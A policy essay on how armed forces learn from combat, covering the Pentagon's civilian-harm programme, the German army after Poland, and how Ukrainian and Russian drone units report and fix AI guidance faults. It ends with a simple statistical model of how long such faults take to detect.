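Lessons also go unused when they sit in databases that nobody has to consult. One Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons in 1994 and received about one request a week. Units had to ask for the lessons by post, and some did not know that the collection existed. Better technology has removed the postal delay, and an AI search tool such as the Army's VICTOR should make stored lessons easier to find, but a busy officer still has to think of asking.

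Software developers can avoid this problem by turning a lesson into a required test. For example, an engineer could keep the video of every slipped lock that crews report, and the army could refuse any new version of the guidance software that fails on one of those clips. The lesson then survives after everyone who remembers the incident has left. This practice, called regression testing, is particularly useful for learned models, which can lose an old skill when engineers retrain them. It works only if the army keeps the clips and insists on the test in its contracts.

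A lesson can also fade because it conflicts with the kind of war a branch prefers to fight. The US Army spent much of the 1960s and early 1970s fighting insurgents in Vietnam. Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that Army leaders approached even that war with what he called the "Army Concept", a preference for conventional battles and heavy firepower. After the withdrawal, the Army rebuilt itself to fight Soviet tanks in Europe, and its main field manual of 1976 paid little attention to insurgency. When an insurgency broke out in Iraq in 2003, American officers had to relearn much of what their predecessors had known. A new counterinsurgency manual came out in December 2006. According to its foreword, the Army had not published one devoted to the subject for 20 years.

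After Vietnam, the US Army commissioned a study of the war's lessons that ran to several volumes, but it chose to prepare mainly for war with the Soviet Union. That choice was defensible, since the Soviet Union was the greater danger and the army built to fight it won quickly against Iraq in 1991. It left officers with little reason to study or teach counterinsurgency, though, so the knowledge fell out of use. Similar preferences could distort lessons about autonomous weapons in either direction. A branch whose budget depends on the weapons may dismiss their failures as early problems that will be fixed, while a branch that fears losing money to them may treat every failure as proof that they do not work.

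### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Armed forces also lose lessons when they close the offices that keep them. The clearest recent example is the Pentagon's work on civilian casualties, which grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tightened the rules for air strikes and for firing near homes. Military analysts then examined what had gone wrong in individual incidents, notably in the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010, which Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis led. By the United Nations' count, Afghan government and international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell while the fighting grew heavier, so the tighter rules are a likely cause, though not the only possible one.

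In 2013 Lewis also reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan had been about ten times as likely as strikes from crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, based on a year of classified data. Many people had assumed the opposite, because drone crews can watch a target for hours. Lewis recommended better training for the drone crews. Only a summary of the study is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drones had harder targets.

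These studies produced good advice, but the Pentagon had no permanent office to make commands follow it. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. That December The New York Times published more than a thousand of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State, and found that investigators had rarely tried to identify root causes or lessons.

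The Pentagon responded with a programme that came closer to a complete lessons-learned system. The strategy it launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more deeply before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to keep the expertise in one place. The centre trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies, and was due to be fully operational by the end of 2025.

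The Trump administration ended the programme that year. The centre survived in name, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by December, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), which draws on an unreleased Pentagon report. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the Pentagon does not let the remaining staff investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments until the department forced him out, said that most of its work was now "neither institutionalized nor operationalized".

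Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, made these cuts against the advice of senior officers, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Members of Congress warned that he may have broken the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*). The United States co-founded a multinational group on protecting civilians but sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

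Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. That is plausible but hard to test, because the centre was fully staffed only briefly before the cuts. The loss of the records is easier to judge. If guidance software shared by many weapons began to pick out the wrong targets, the evidence would be scattered reports of dead civilians from different places, and analysts would need to compare those reports to find the common cause. Rose and Allam report that the Pentagon may restore part of the programme. New staff could rebuild the training fairly quickly, but old case files would be much harder to replace.

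### The German army between Poland and France

The German army invaded Poland on 1 September 1939 and had defeated it by early October. Despite the quick victory, its high command ordered units to report on their own performance. The historian Williamson Murray, in *The German Response to Victory in Poland* (1981), found that higher headquarters wrote more critical reports. Generals complained that the infantry attacked too cautiously, that some units marched and guarded themselves carelessly, and that many reserve divisions were badly trained. Tanks that drove into the outskirts of Warsaw without enough infantry suffered heavy losses.

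The high command turned the reports into training instructions within weeks, and the army spent the winter practising what it had done badly. Its four "light divisions", which combined motorised infantry with a few tanks, had proved too weak, so it also converted them into full armoured divisions before it attacked France on 10 May 1940.

Several things that GAO later found missing in the US Army were in place here. The headquarters that read the reports could also order training, so it did not have to persuade independent schools to take an interest, and it kept checking the training's progress. Most of the officers who had seen the mistakes in September were still in the army in the winter, and they knew they would soon fight again, against a stronger enemy. They could also criticise their troops without being treated as disloyal, at least by other officers.

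Luck and self-interest also helped. Hitler had wanted to attack in November 1939, but bad weather and changes of plan delayed him until May, which gave the army seven months to train. Its commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, thought a November attack reckless and cited the infantry's poor showing in Poland as an argument against it, which enraged Hitler. Some of the generals' candour therefore served to oppose the attack as well as to improve the army. Nobody can say how much the retraining contributed to the victory, because the plan to advance through the Ardennes and the French command's mistakes also mattered a great deal.

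While the German army was retraining successfully, the navy was sending submarines to sea with defective torpedoes. From the autumn of 1939 crews reported much the same faults that American crews would meet two years later, but the navy's torpedo experts were slow to accept the complaints. During the invasion of Norway in April 1940, submarines repeatedly attacked British warships and transports and achieved almost nothing. The navy did not fully fix the depth fault until 1942. The army could correct its faults by giving orders to its own people, but the submariners depended on someone else to admit a mistake, as a drone unit with faulty software would.

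After the invasion of Poland, the German army corrected only what its leaders counted as failure. German forces murdered thousands of Polish civilians and prisoners during and after the campaign. General Johannes Blaskowitz, who commanded the army in occupied Poland, protested in writing about killings by the SS. Hitler dismissed the complaints, and Blaskowitz lost his post in May 1940. A lessons-learned system can be fast and candid about performance failures while the people who run it ignore harm to civilians.

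### How the US and NATO learn from Ukraine

The United States and NATO have never had so much access to an ally's experience of a major war while it was still going on. At first they assigned few people to study it. Defense One (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Joint Staff's lessons division had nobody working solely on Ukraine, and CALL had four analysts. These numbers understate the effort, because other parts of the Army had published many reports on the war, but the bodies responsible for spreading lessons across the forces were treating it as one subject among many.

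The DoD Office of Inspector General has since examined how well the department learns from the war, but its report, *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations, Insights, and Lessons* (2025), is classified, and the office has not released a redacted version. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the problems GAO found in the training mission are typical.

Some published analysis arrives slowly. The US Army War College released *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia Ukraine War 2024* on 28 August 2026, 20 months after the end of the year it covers. NATO's lessons centre, JALLC, was faster with *Operational and Tactical Level Observations from Russia's war against Ukraine*, which uses material from November 2024 to October 2025, including documents from member states and entries in the NATO portal. A delay of a year or more matters little for a study of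 mobilisation or casualties, but it makes a study nearly useless for finding a fault in drone software, because most units will have a different version by then.

JATEC, the joint centre in Bydgoszcz, can shorten the path because its allied staff work alongside Ukrainians and can question people with recent experience of the war. But JATEC cannot order any ally to change its training or equipment, so its findings still have to pass through each country's procedures. Some countries are acting, including the Netherlands, where the commander of the armed forces announced in March 2026 the recruitment of 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units, according to HCSS's *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), a Dutch study of the war.

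Curtis Buzzard, a retired US lieutenant general, ran the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine's forces and made more than 30 trips to the country in two years. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (2026), he argues that "watching a war is not the same as learning from it." His learning cycle resembles NATO's formal process, but he emphasizes speed because the advantage goes to whichever side completes the cycle faster. He wants Western forces to test equipment with Ukraine and treat battlefield data as a strategic resource.

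A lessons programme that completed every step perfectly, and took two years to do it, would satisfy most of GAO's criteria and fail Buzzard's.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the US defence budget, has complained of the same problem. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" among the weaknesses that American operations in 2026 had exposed. The passage does not mention Ukraine and gives no examples, so it is better evidence of the senators' impatience than of any particular failure. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, takes a similar view in *Fast Following* (2026). He writes that lessons now travel between armies in weeks, but that Western forces remain slow to copy innovations that others have proved in combat.

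Many American officers reply that their army would fight differently. Ukraine and Russia have fought for years along a nearly static front, and neither side controls the air. In this view, drones dominate there because both armies are poor at manoeuvre, and a US force with strong air power and well-coordinated tanks, infantry and artillery would suffer much less from them.

An exercise in Germany in April and May 2026 tested part of this claim. About 3,500 Americans took part, most of them from an armoured brigade, and Ukrainian drone teams joined the opposing force. The account in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* (Andreasen, 2026) comes from the officer who coordinated the Ukrainians' participation. The Ukrainian drones found the brigade's moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised. Although the brigade had its standard jamming and counter-drone equipment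 and the Ukrainians operated under artificial limits, they destroyed the brigade in the simulation. The controllers had to return "destroyed" vehicles to the battle to keep the exercise going.

Andreasen had expected this result and hoped it would persuade Army leaders to buy and train with drones faster, so he is not a neutral witness. One exercise also cannot show how a long air campaign beforehand would have affected the drone teams. But officers who say that American manoeuvre would defeat the drones now have to explain why it did not do so in Bavaria. Andreasen writes that he still hears this argument from people who use it to avoid discussing the Army's own weaknesses. If he is right, the Army risks repeating its mistake after Vietnam, when it neglected experience that did not fit the war it wanted to fight.

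The reply is stronger for guidance software. A model that Ukrainian engineers trained on Russian vehicles in farmland might fail over jungle or open sea in ways no Ukrainian crew has seen, and some of the faults that trouble Ukrainian crews might never appear there. Ukraine's list of known faults would therefore be of limited use to an ally. What Ukraine has learned about finding faults should transfer much better, because wherever they fought, American forces would need to know which flight data to keep and how to tell a slipped lock from jamming.

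## How front-line experience changes drones in Ukraine and Russia

Most changes to Ukrainian drones begin outside any official lessons-learned system. A pilot with a problem writes to the drone's manufacturer, which may send out a new version before any headquarters hears of the fault. In *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026) traced this process through news coverage, white papers and analysts' reports. They concluded that soldiers had driven much of the development of Ukraine's drones, but could do so on a large scale only because firms took up their ideas quickly. They also warned that failed modifications seldom make the news, so their evidence makes the process look safer and more effective than it is.

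### From complaint to new version

Soldiers usually first send complaints to factories as messages on Signal and Telegram, often in groups that include the maker's engineers. One crew that flies a German drone, the HX-2, has a support chat with its manufacturer, Helsing, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). Many makers also send staff to live with units, hire former soldiers and train pilots themselves. A representative of one foreign company told Forbes that reports from Ukraine had not fully shown how its drones performed, and that its developers had to go to the front and fly them.

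Meanwhile the unit tries to solve the problem itself. Many drone battalions have a workshop of ten to twelve soldiers, often engineers or technicians in civilian life, who repair, test and modify drones. They can change an antenna, a propeller or a camera, or switch the drones to another frequency if the Russians start jamming one. They usually can't change the guidance software, because makers encrypt it, so even a unit with excellent technicians has to go back to the manufacturer when a target lock slips.

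The maker then changes the software and ships it. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, the founder of a Kyiv drone laboratory told Bloomberg that Helsing updated its Altra targeting software every week to correct errors that had appeared in use. NORDA Dynamics, which makes the Underdog module, had reached its fifth software version by the summer of 2025. The New York Times reported that early modules could steer a drone for the last 400 metres, and that the fifth version could do so for the last 2,000.

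Units hear about changes from one another. Soldiers post photographs, videos and sometimes code, and commanders compare notes in Signal groups. An assault brigade's drone laboratory that The Philadelphia Inquirer visited in 2025 regularly told other Ukrainian forces and private manufacturers how Russian technology was changing. It also kept in touch with NATO allies and with European companies that had come to test their products. These exchanges did not need approval, and recipients did not have to act on what they learned.

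### The organisations around the loop

Ukraine's government mostly tries to speed up this loop. Brave1, the state defence-technology cluster, gives firms grants and connects them with units that will test their products. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) describes Brave1 as a pipeline that brings commercial technology into combat within weeks. In April 2025 Brave1 opened Brave1 Market, where units spend the points they earn. A unit that dislikes a drone can order a different one. The commander of a marine drone company told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that some manufacturers had adjusted their drones to his unit's needs.

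Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. Robert Brovdi, who took command of the branch in June 2025, had led "Magyar's Birds", one of the most successful drone units in the army. Berthelsen and Hartmann cite his appointment as an example of front-line experience moving up the hierarchy. But most drone crews serve in ordinary brigades, which choose much of their own equipment, so good ideas from the branch's leaders do not automatically reach them.

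Ukraine's testing has been as informal as the rest of the feedback loop. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, said in late 2024 that no national test existed and that "everything is dependent on the unit or the brigade", according to The Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*. The 2026 government trial of seven guidance systems shows that this is beginning to change. But the government used that trial to decide which products to recommend for purchase, and it would not reveal a fault introduced by a later software update.

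### How long a change takes

Published times from complaint to change range from hours to most of a year, depending on what has to change. A workshop can often switch frequencies within hours by adjusting or replacing a radio. A maker whose software is already in use can send out corrections in days or weeks. At a 2023 conference that Brave1 held with the Pentagon's innovation unit, participants described a three-month innovation cycle on the battlefield, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Redesigning an aircraft takes longer. The American company Shield AI needed eight months of changes in 2024 before its V-BAT surveillance drone passed Ukraine's jamming tests, Fortune (2025) reported.

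None of these figures measures the time from the first complaint to the day the last affected unit has a working fix. Weekly updates show how often a maker ships software, not how long a fault lasts. If engineers can't reproduce a slipping target lock in the laboratory, the fault could persist through 20 weekly updates. Many of the people quoted also had something to sell, and nobody publishes the complaints that led to no change.

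### Russia's route

Russia has a similar feedback loop for some of its weapons. According to Ruzic, engineers at ZALA, which makes the Lancet, respond within weeks when operators report too little range, a weak warhead or vulnerable communications. The upgrades reach the front without formal certification, and data from each attack feed into the next production run. Ruzic adds that Russian secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failure rates.

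The more centralised route is Rubicon, a drone centre that Russia's defence ministry set up in 2024. Rubicon has its own combat detachments of selected crews, tests equipment, develops tactics and trains other units. Other Russian units can be ordered to change their training or equipment based on what Rubicon's crews learn, so the lessons don't have to spread by soldiers copying each other.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the damage Rubicon has done. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles and drone launch sites. These losses show that Rubicon is dangerous, but they are only indirect evidence of how it learns. There seems to be no public account of what the centre does when its guidance software fails.

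Ukraine's feedback loop probably starts sooner, since any pilot can trigger it with a message, but Russia's should spread changes more widely once the central authorities decide on them. If the Lancet's lock-on function did disappear from use within weeks in early 2024, Russia withdrew a faulty feature from a whole fleet, which was easier because one company makes the Lancet. Such a withdrawal would be much harder for Ukraine, because dozens of firms sell guidance systems and many brigades buy their own.

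Centralisation also has drawbacks. Rubicon's crews are better trained and supplied than most, so they may never encounter a fault that affects an ordinary regiment with worn-out cameras. The centre can also spread a wrong conclusion by order.

### Which faults the loop punishes

Ukrainian makers' reputations suffer quickly when their drones miss. Manufacturers deal directly with front-line units and have to defend their reputations in real time, according to Mykola Bielieskov, an analyst at the military charity Come Back Alive, in Business Insider's *Not All Mid-Range Drones, Ukraine’s New Ace, Arrive War-Ready* (2026). A test pilot with the call sign Spring told the outlet that the first mid-range drone her team tested had changed so much since early 2025 that it now counted as a new system. Other pilots were getting results with it.

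This pressure acts on the problems users can see, and users sometimes blame the wrong cause. In 2024, one firm's badly configured kits apparently led many units to give up on AI guidance altogether, including products that might have worked.

A manufacturer may lose no orders when its drone hits the wrong person. In a hypothetical comparison, module A hits its target 600 times in 1,000 flights and strikes the wrong people four times, while module B hits its target 550 times in 1,000 flights and strikes the wrong people once in 2,000. If crews find out about one such strike in ten, a brigade that flies module A 1,000 times has about a two in three chance of hearing of none. It will certainly notice the 50 extra hits, so on the evidence it has, it would be right to order module A, even though that module strikes the wrong people eight times as often.

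The numbers are invented, and no public collection of complaints could show how often this happens. The few documented cases give partial support. Shield AI made its V-BAT drone resistant enough to jamming within eight months. Yet Reuters found that the drone had crashed more than 50 times and that its propeller had cut off two of a Romanian navy official's fingers during a company exercise, repeating an earlier accident. A propeller injury is far easier to notice than a wrongful strike, and it still happened again. However, Reuters relied partly on former employees and a whistleblower complaint, and a dangerous propeller is a different engineering problem from a vulnerable radio.

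By contrast, engineers doing routine checks on Anduril's Altius, an American drone that can scout or carry a warhead, found that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The account comes from Anduril, but it is plausible because the people in danger were standing beside the launcher and could stop the test.

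The feedback loop therefore catches the safety failures that endanger people who can complain to the maker. Crews have the most influence because they use the drone and often choose it. Infantry in the next trench have some because their commanders can complain to the drone unit, while civilians in a Russian-held village have almost none.

### The case for speed as a safety mechanism

Defenders of the fast loop can argue that it is still the best protection available. A fault that lasts a week will hurt fewer people than one that lasts a year. Ruzic says Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Conditions at the front would change many times in that period, so a certificate issued at the start would mean little. Engineers who sit with crews also see failures that no test range reproduces.

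Soldiers also have their own reasons to reject unsafe weapons. McInnis and Shepers, who run a company that markets Ukrainian drone technology abroad, argue in the Breaking Defense article *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* that trust will probably decide whether soldiers adopt autonomous systems. They write that in sustained combat, fully autonomous systems have trouble telling friendly drones from enemy ones, so soldiers prefer to keep control. In recent Ukrainian interceptors, the operator still selects the target and can call off the attack. If they are right, a maker whose product endangers its own side loses customers. Ukrainian units have reportedly been reluctant to use AI targeting near their own lines, which fits this view. But those units dealt with the danger by limiting where they used the software, and there is no sign that their caution led makers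 to correct it.

The strongest technical argument for fast updates is that misses and wrongful strikes often have the same cause, so a maker trying only to increase hits can also make the drone safer. But the two aims sometimes conflict. When crews complain that software fails to recognise camouflaged trucks, the quickest remedy is to lower the recognition threshold, which also makes the drone more likely to strike a farmer's tractor. A maker who hears only about the missed trucks has a strong incentive to make that change. Fast distribution also spreads faulty updates quickly, and frequent updates leave little time to check whether a correction has broken something else.

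Defenders of the feedback loop between pilots and manufacturers are probably right that Ukraine could not replace it with slow certification during the war. But speed only helps with problems that are reported to manufacturers. A small team could examine suspected wrongful strikes and send the video to manufacturers through the same channels pilots use. This would give manufacturers a reason to correct faults that don't lose them orders.

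### Western drones that Ukrainian units gave up

The feedback loop between crews and manufacturers is weaker when a foreign government pays for the drone, because the crew that complains is not the customer. Ivan Kaunov, a pilot who later developed his own reconnaissance drones, tried early in the war to interest Western manufacturers in how Russian jamming affected navigation. One advised him to "tighten the antenna", he told The Kyiv Independent.

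Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 because they lost their links and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The reported cause was jamming, not the drone's AI, but the case shows how far news of a serious fault travels.

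Anduril did not deny having had problems. It said that early in the war, jamming had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, and that its engineers had since worked beside Ukrainian units almost continuously. It also said its drones had hit many valuable Russian targets. Its small helicopter drone, the Ghost, also struggled with jamming, and Anduril redesigned it as the Ghost X. The new model reached the front in December 2023, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Acuna thought the Ghost X had failed too, and that Anduril had put its effort into publicity instead of fixing it.

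Helsing's case is less clear. In 2024 the company agreed to supply 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, built with a Ukrainian partner and paid for by Germany. It had delivered about half by November 2025. According to a German defence ministry presentation from that month, which Bloomberg later saw, about 40 percent of the delivered drones were still in Ukrainian stores. Critics in Ukraine thought them too expensive and ineffective. The parties were switching the rest of the order to the newer HX-2, but only a quarter of the HX-2s managed to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, the Kyiv Post reported, citing Bloomberg.

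According to the same presentation, both models lacked the parts needed for terminal guidance, mid-flight navigation and finding targets by camera. If so, some units that rejected Helsing's AI drones had never tried the AI. Helsing, however, knew of cases where its software had finished an attack after the crew lost the video feed.

Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation, rejected many of its findings, including the launch failures, and said the switch to the HX-2 had been part of the contract from the start. A German ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that, according to three of Bloomberg's sources, Russian jamming was cutting the drones' links and Germany would not order more until Ukraine showed interest.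 Helsing replied that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2 and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

Not every unit gave up on the HF-1. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant whose unit fights near Pokrovsk, told DW in 2026 that the drone had performed badly at first. He said Helsing had acted on complaints, and the drone had since hit more than half its targets in that area. By then his unit was flying the HX-2. When DW's reporter watched, the motor failed to start, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and the crew abandoned the flight in bad weather. The drone hit a truck on a later mission. By October 2026, a defence industry source was describing growing demand and thousands of missions (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian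 demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). That source probably has a commercial interest, but Karpyuk's account makes it likely that the drones improved for units that kept using them and kept complaining.

### Did other buyers find out?

Several governments bought Altius after the SBU dropped it. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* reports that Britain announced a £30 million package of the drones for Ukraine in March 2025, to counter Russia in the Black Sea. Taiwan received its first batch that August. In November the Pentagon announced another purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the same day as a US Air Force demonstration. Two of the drones crashed in tests that month, one after falling 8,000 feet.

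These buyers may have known about the SBU's experience and decided that a newer version, or a different use, would do better. Britain said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with its drones, and jamming may be lighter over the sea than over the trenches. But a buyer without contacts in the SBU would have had trouble learning about that experience. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that the country's secrecy laws restrict information about the effectiveness of weapons, and the press did not report the SBU's decision widely until late 2025.

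Sellers can advertise freely. Acuna described agents who offer foreign companies a three-day visit for about €3,800, during which a Ukrainian unit evaluates their drone, usually west of Kyiv and far from the front. A company can then call its product "battle-tested", but a buyer in Taiwan or Germany learns almost nothing from that phrase about whether the drone works under Russian jamming.

Germany knew more than most buyers about the poor results of Helsing's drones in Ukraine, because it was paying for them and its own officials had compiled the results. But in Germany's trials in October 2025, the HX-2 succeeded on all 17 test flights, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). After the reports from Ukraine appeared, the members of parliament responsible for defence saw no risk to the planned purchase, according to Table.Media's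 *Helsing drones* (January 2026). In February, the budget committee approved orders worth €540 million from Helsing and its competitor Stark, according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

The ministry took some account of the warning signs. Its firm orders cover only qualifying the drones, and larger orders have to wait for the results, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reported that both companies' drones had passed trials with live warheads by mid-November 2026, and that the procurement office expected the first deliveries before the end of the year. Buying in stages gives Germany a chance to catch faults before it has thousands of drones, provided the tests include the conditions that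 caused trouble in Ukraine.

The German army may not learn all of those conditions from the crews. Soldiers told DW they had found several shortcomings in the HX-2 but did not want to make them public, and that Helsing's representatives would soon come to look into them. Keeping such faults from the Russians is sensible, but it means the German army may depend on the manufacturer to pass on what Ukrainian soldiers have found.

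### The cost of variety

Ukraine's defence industry had more than 800 companies by the end of 2024, and the government approved over 500 new types of weapons and equipment that year. This variety limits how far any one fault can spread but makes faults harder to recognise, since two crews may be using different versions of the same module. However, CSIS found that many developers build on the same open-source computer-vision models. Products from competing firms may therefore share a weakness that neither firm has noticed.

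Workshops add further differences between drones. If a workshop fits a cheaper camera, the guidance software may lose targets it used to hold. The maker can't reproduce the fault with the original camera, so it and the crew may reasonably disagree about whether the module works.

Fixes also spread unevenly. Berthelsen and Hartmann found that skilled soldiers and new technology tend to go to the units that already use drones best. Makers also have the closest contact with those units, so an elite brigade may receive a corrected version while an ordinary one is still flying the old software. The two researchers also warn that these close ties create a risk of corruption. Even without corruption, a commander who depends on a company for early access to new drones has some reason not to complain about it in front of other brigades.

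There is no public sign of a common fault notice that tells every unit with a particular module what is wrong and what to do until a correction arrives. Civil aviation authorities issue binding notices of this kind for aircraft. Suppose 40 Ukrainian units each fly the same module 25 times a month, and in one flight in 50 the lock jumps to another object. Each unit would see this about once every two months and probably blame the pilot, but the 20 cases a month across all units would be enough to reveal a pattern if someone compared them.

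Brave1 Market would be a natural place to start sending warnings about faults, since it has a record of what units have ordered there and could contact them privately. Makers would object that the warnings would reveal their drones' weak points to competitors, and warnings sent to hundreds of units might well leak to Russia. A warning could be vague about the cause and still be useful, for example by telling crews not to lock on near trees with a certain software version. Warnings sent this way would not reach units whose drones came from charities or foreign governments, as many of the Western models did.

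## How fast a fault spreads and how fast a fix arrives

A warning about a faulty module helps only units that have not yet encountered the fault. The number of failures before the fix arrives depends on how often the fault occurs, how many drones fly with it each day, how many failures are reported with the right cause, and the correction lag. The correction lag is the time from the first report of a fault until the units that need the fix have it. No army publishes all four figures for any drone, but a simple model shows how they combine.

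### A model of detection and delay

Let *f* be the fault rate, the chance that the fault causes a failure on any one sortie (one flight by one drone). Let *r* be the reporting share, the proportion of those failures that someone reports with their true cause. Each sortie then produces a useful report with probability *f* × *r*, and the chance that *n* sorties produce none is (1 − *fr*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*frn*). An army therefore has a 95 percent chance of at least one useful report after *n* = ln 20 ÷ (*fr*) sorties, or about 3/(*fr*). By then the fault will have caused about 3/*r* failures.

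Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 sorties and crews correctly report a tenth of the failures. It would take 30,000 sorties to have a 95 percent chance of at least one correct report, and about 30 failures would occur in that time. At 1,000 sorties a day, that is 30 days. If the fix then takes 14 days to arrive, 14 more failures would occur, for a total of about 44. These inputs are illustrative, and 95 percent is a cautious standard. On average, the first useful report would come after ten days and ten failures.

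The number of failures before the first report, 3/*r*, depends only on *r*, the share of failures that crews correctly report. A fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many sorties to find but causes just as many failures before then. If crews correctly report one failure in 100 instead of one in 10, the number rises from 30 to 300.

The model underestimates failures because it assumes that a single report is enough to start the correction. If the correction has to wait for three reports, the number the US Army requires before it calls something a trend, the number of failures rises from 30 to about 63. Analysts also have to separate correct reports from mistaken ones. If crews wrongly blame the software on one sortie in 500, 30,000 sorties will produce about 60 mistaken reports and three correct ones.

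### Ukraine's sortie figures

Ukraine's drone units carried out 449,000 missions in July 2026, or about 14,500 a day (Чиренко, *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць*, 2026). The Unmanned Systems Forces alone flew 435,700 strike missions from September to November, about 4,800 a day (h.ua, *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці*, 2026). The 1.8 million results crews entered in Mission Control in September are a poorer guide to drone use because they include artillery missions (Укрінформ, *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій*, 2026).

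None of these counts shows how many drones used AI guidance, or whose guidance they used. Use is divided among the 70 or more AI targeting systems in service, and more than 200 companies make AI drones, according to УНН's *Понад 70 систем зі штучним інтелектом допомагають Силам оборони вражати цілі* (2026). If a tenth of July's missions used AI guidance and were spread evenly over 70 systems, each system would have guided about 21 missions a day. The table applies the same fault rate, reporting share and lag to fleets of different sizes.

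| Drones that share the faulty software | Sorties a day | Days until a report is 95% sure | Failures by then | Failures during a 14-day lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 70 systems with equal use | 21 | about 1,430 | 30 | fewer than 1 | 30 |
| A widely used module | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Every strike drone of the Unmanned Systems Forces | 4,800 | 6 | 30 | 67 | 97 |
| Every Ukrainian drone mission in July | 14,500 | 2 | 30 | 203 | 233 |

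In the smallest fleet, the fault would cause one failure about every seven weeks and would probably outlast the software. Probably nobody would connect the failures. In the largest fleet, the same fault would become apparent within two days, but it would then cause about 14 failures a day until the fix arrived.

Ukraine's defence ministry wants computer vision and AI on every front-line drone, according to ZN.ua's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ*. The whole front is unlikely to run a single version while so many companies compete, so the last row is an upper limit.

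Russia's Lancet is closer to the top of the table. Ukraine reported intercepting 719 of them in September (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September*, 2026), which implies that Russia launched at least 24 a day. At 50 launches a day, a fault that occurred once in 1,000 launches would take about 600 days to find, while a lock-on failure that occurred once in 20 would take 12 days. That may help explain how Russia apparently withdrew the Lancet's lock-on function within weeks in early 2024, although the launch rate was probably different then.

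### Why hit rates reveal little

An army could also look for a fall in the hit rate, which does not require any crew to name a cause. But small falls are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose one version of the software hits 50 percent of the time and a new one hits 48 percent. The standard formula for the number of sorties needed with each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

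where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally good (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference (the power). The answer is about 9,800 sorties with each version. By then the worse version will have missed nearly 200 targets that the better one would have hit.

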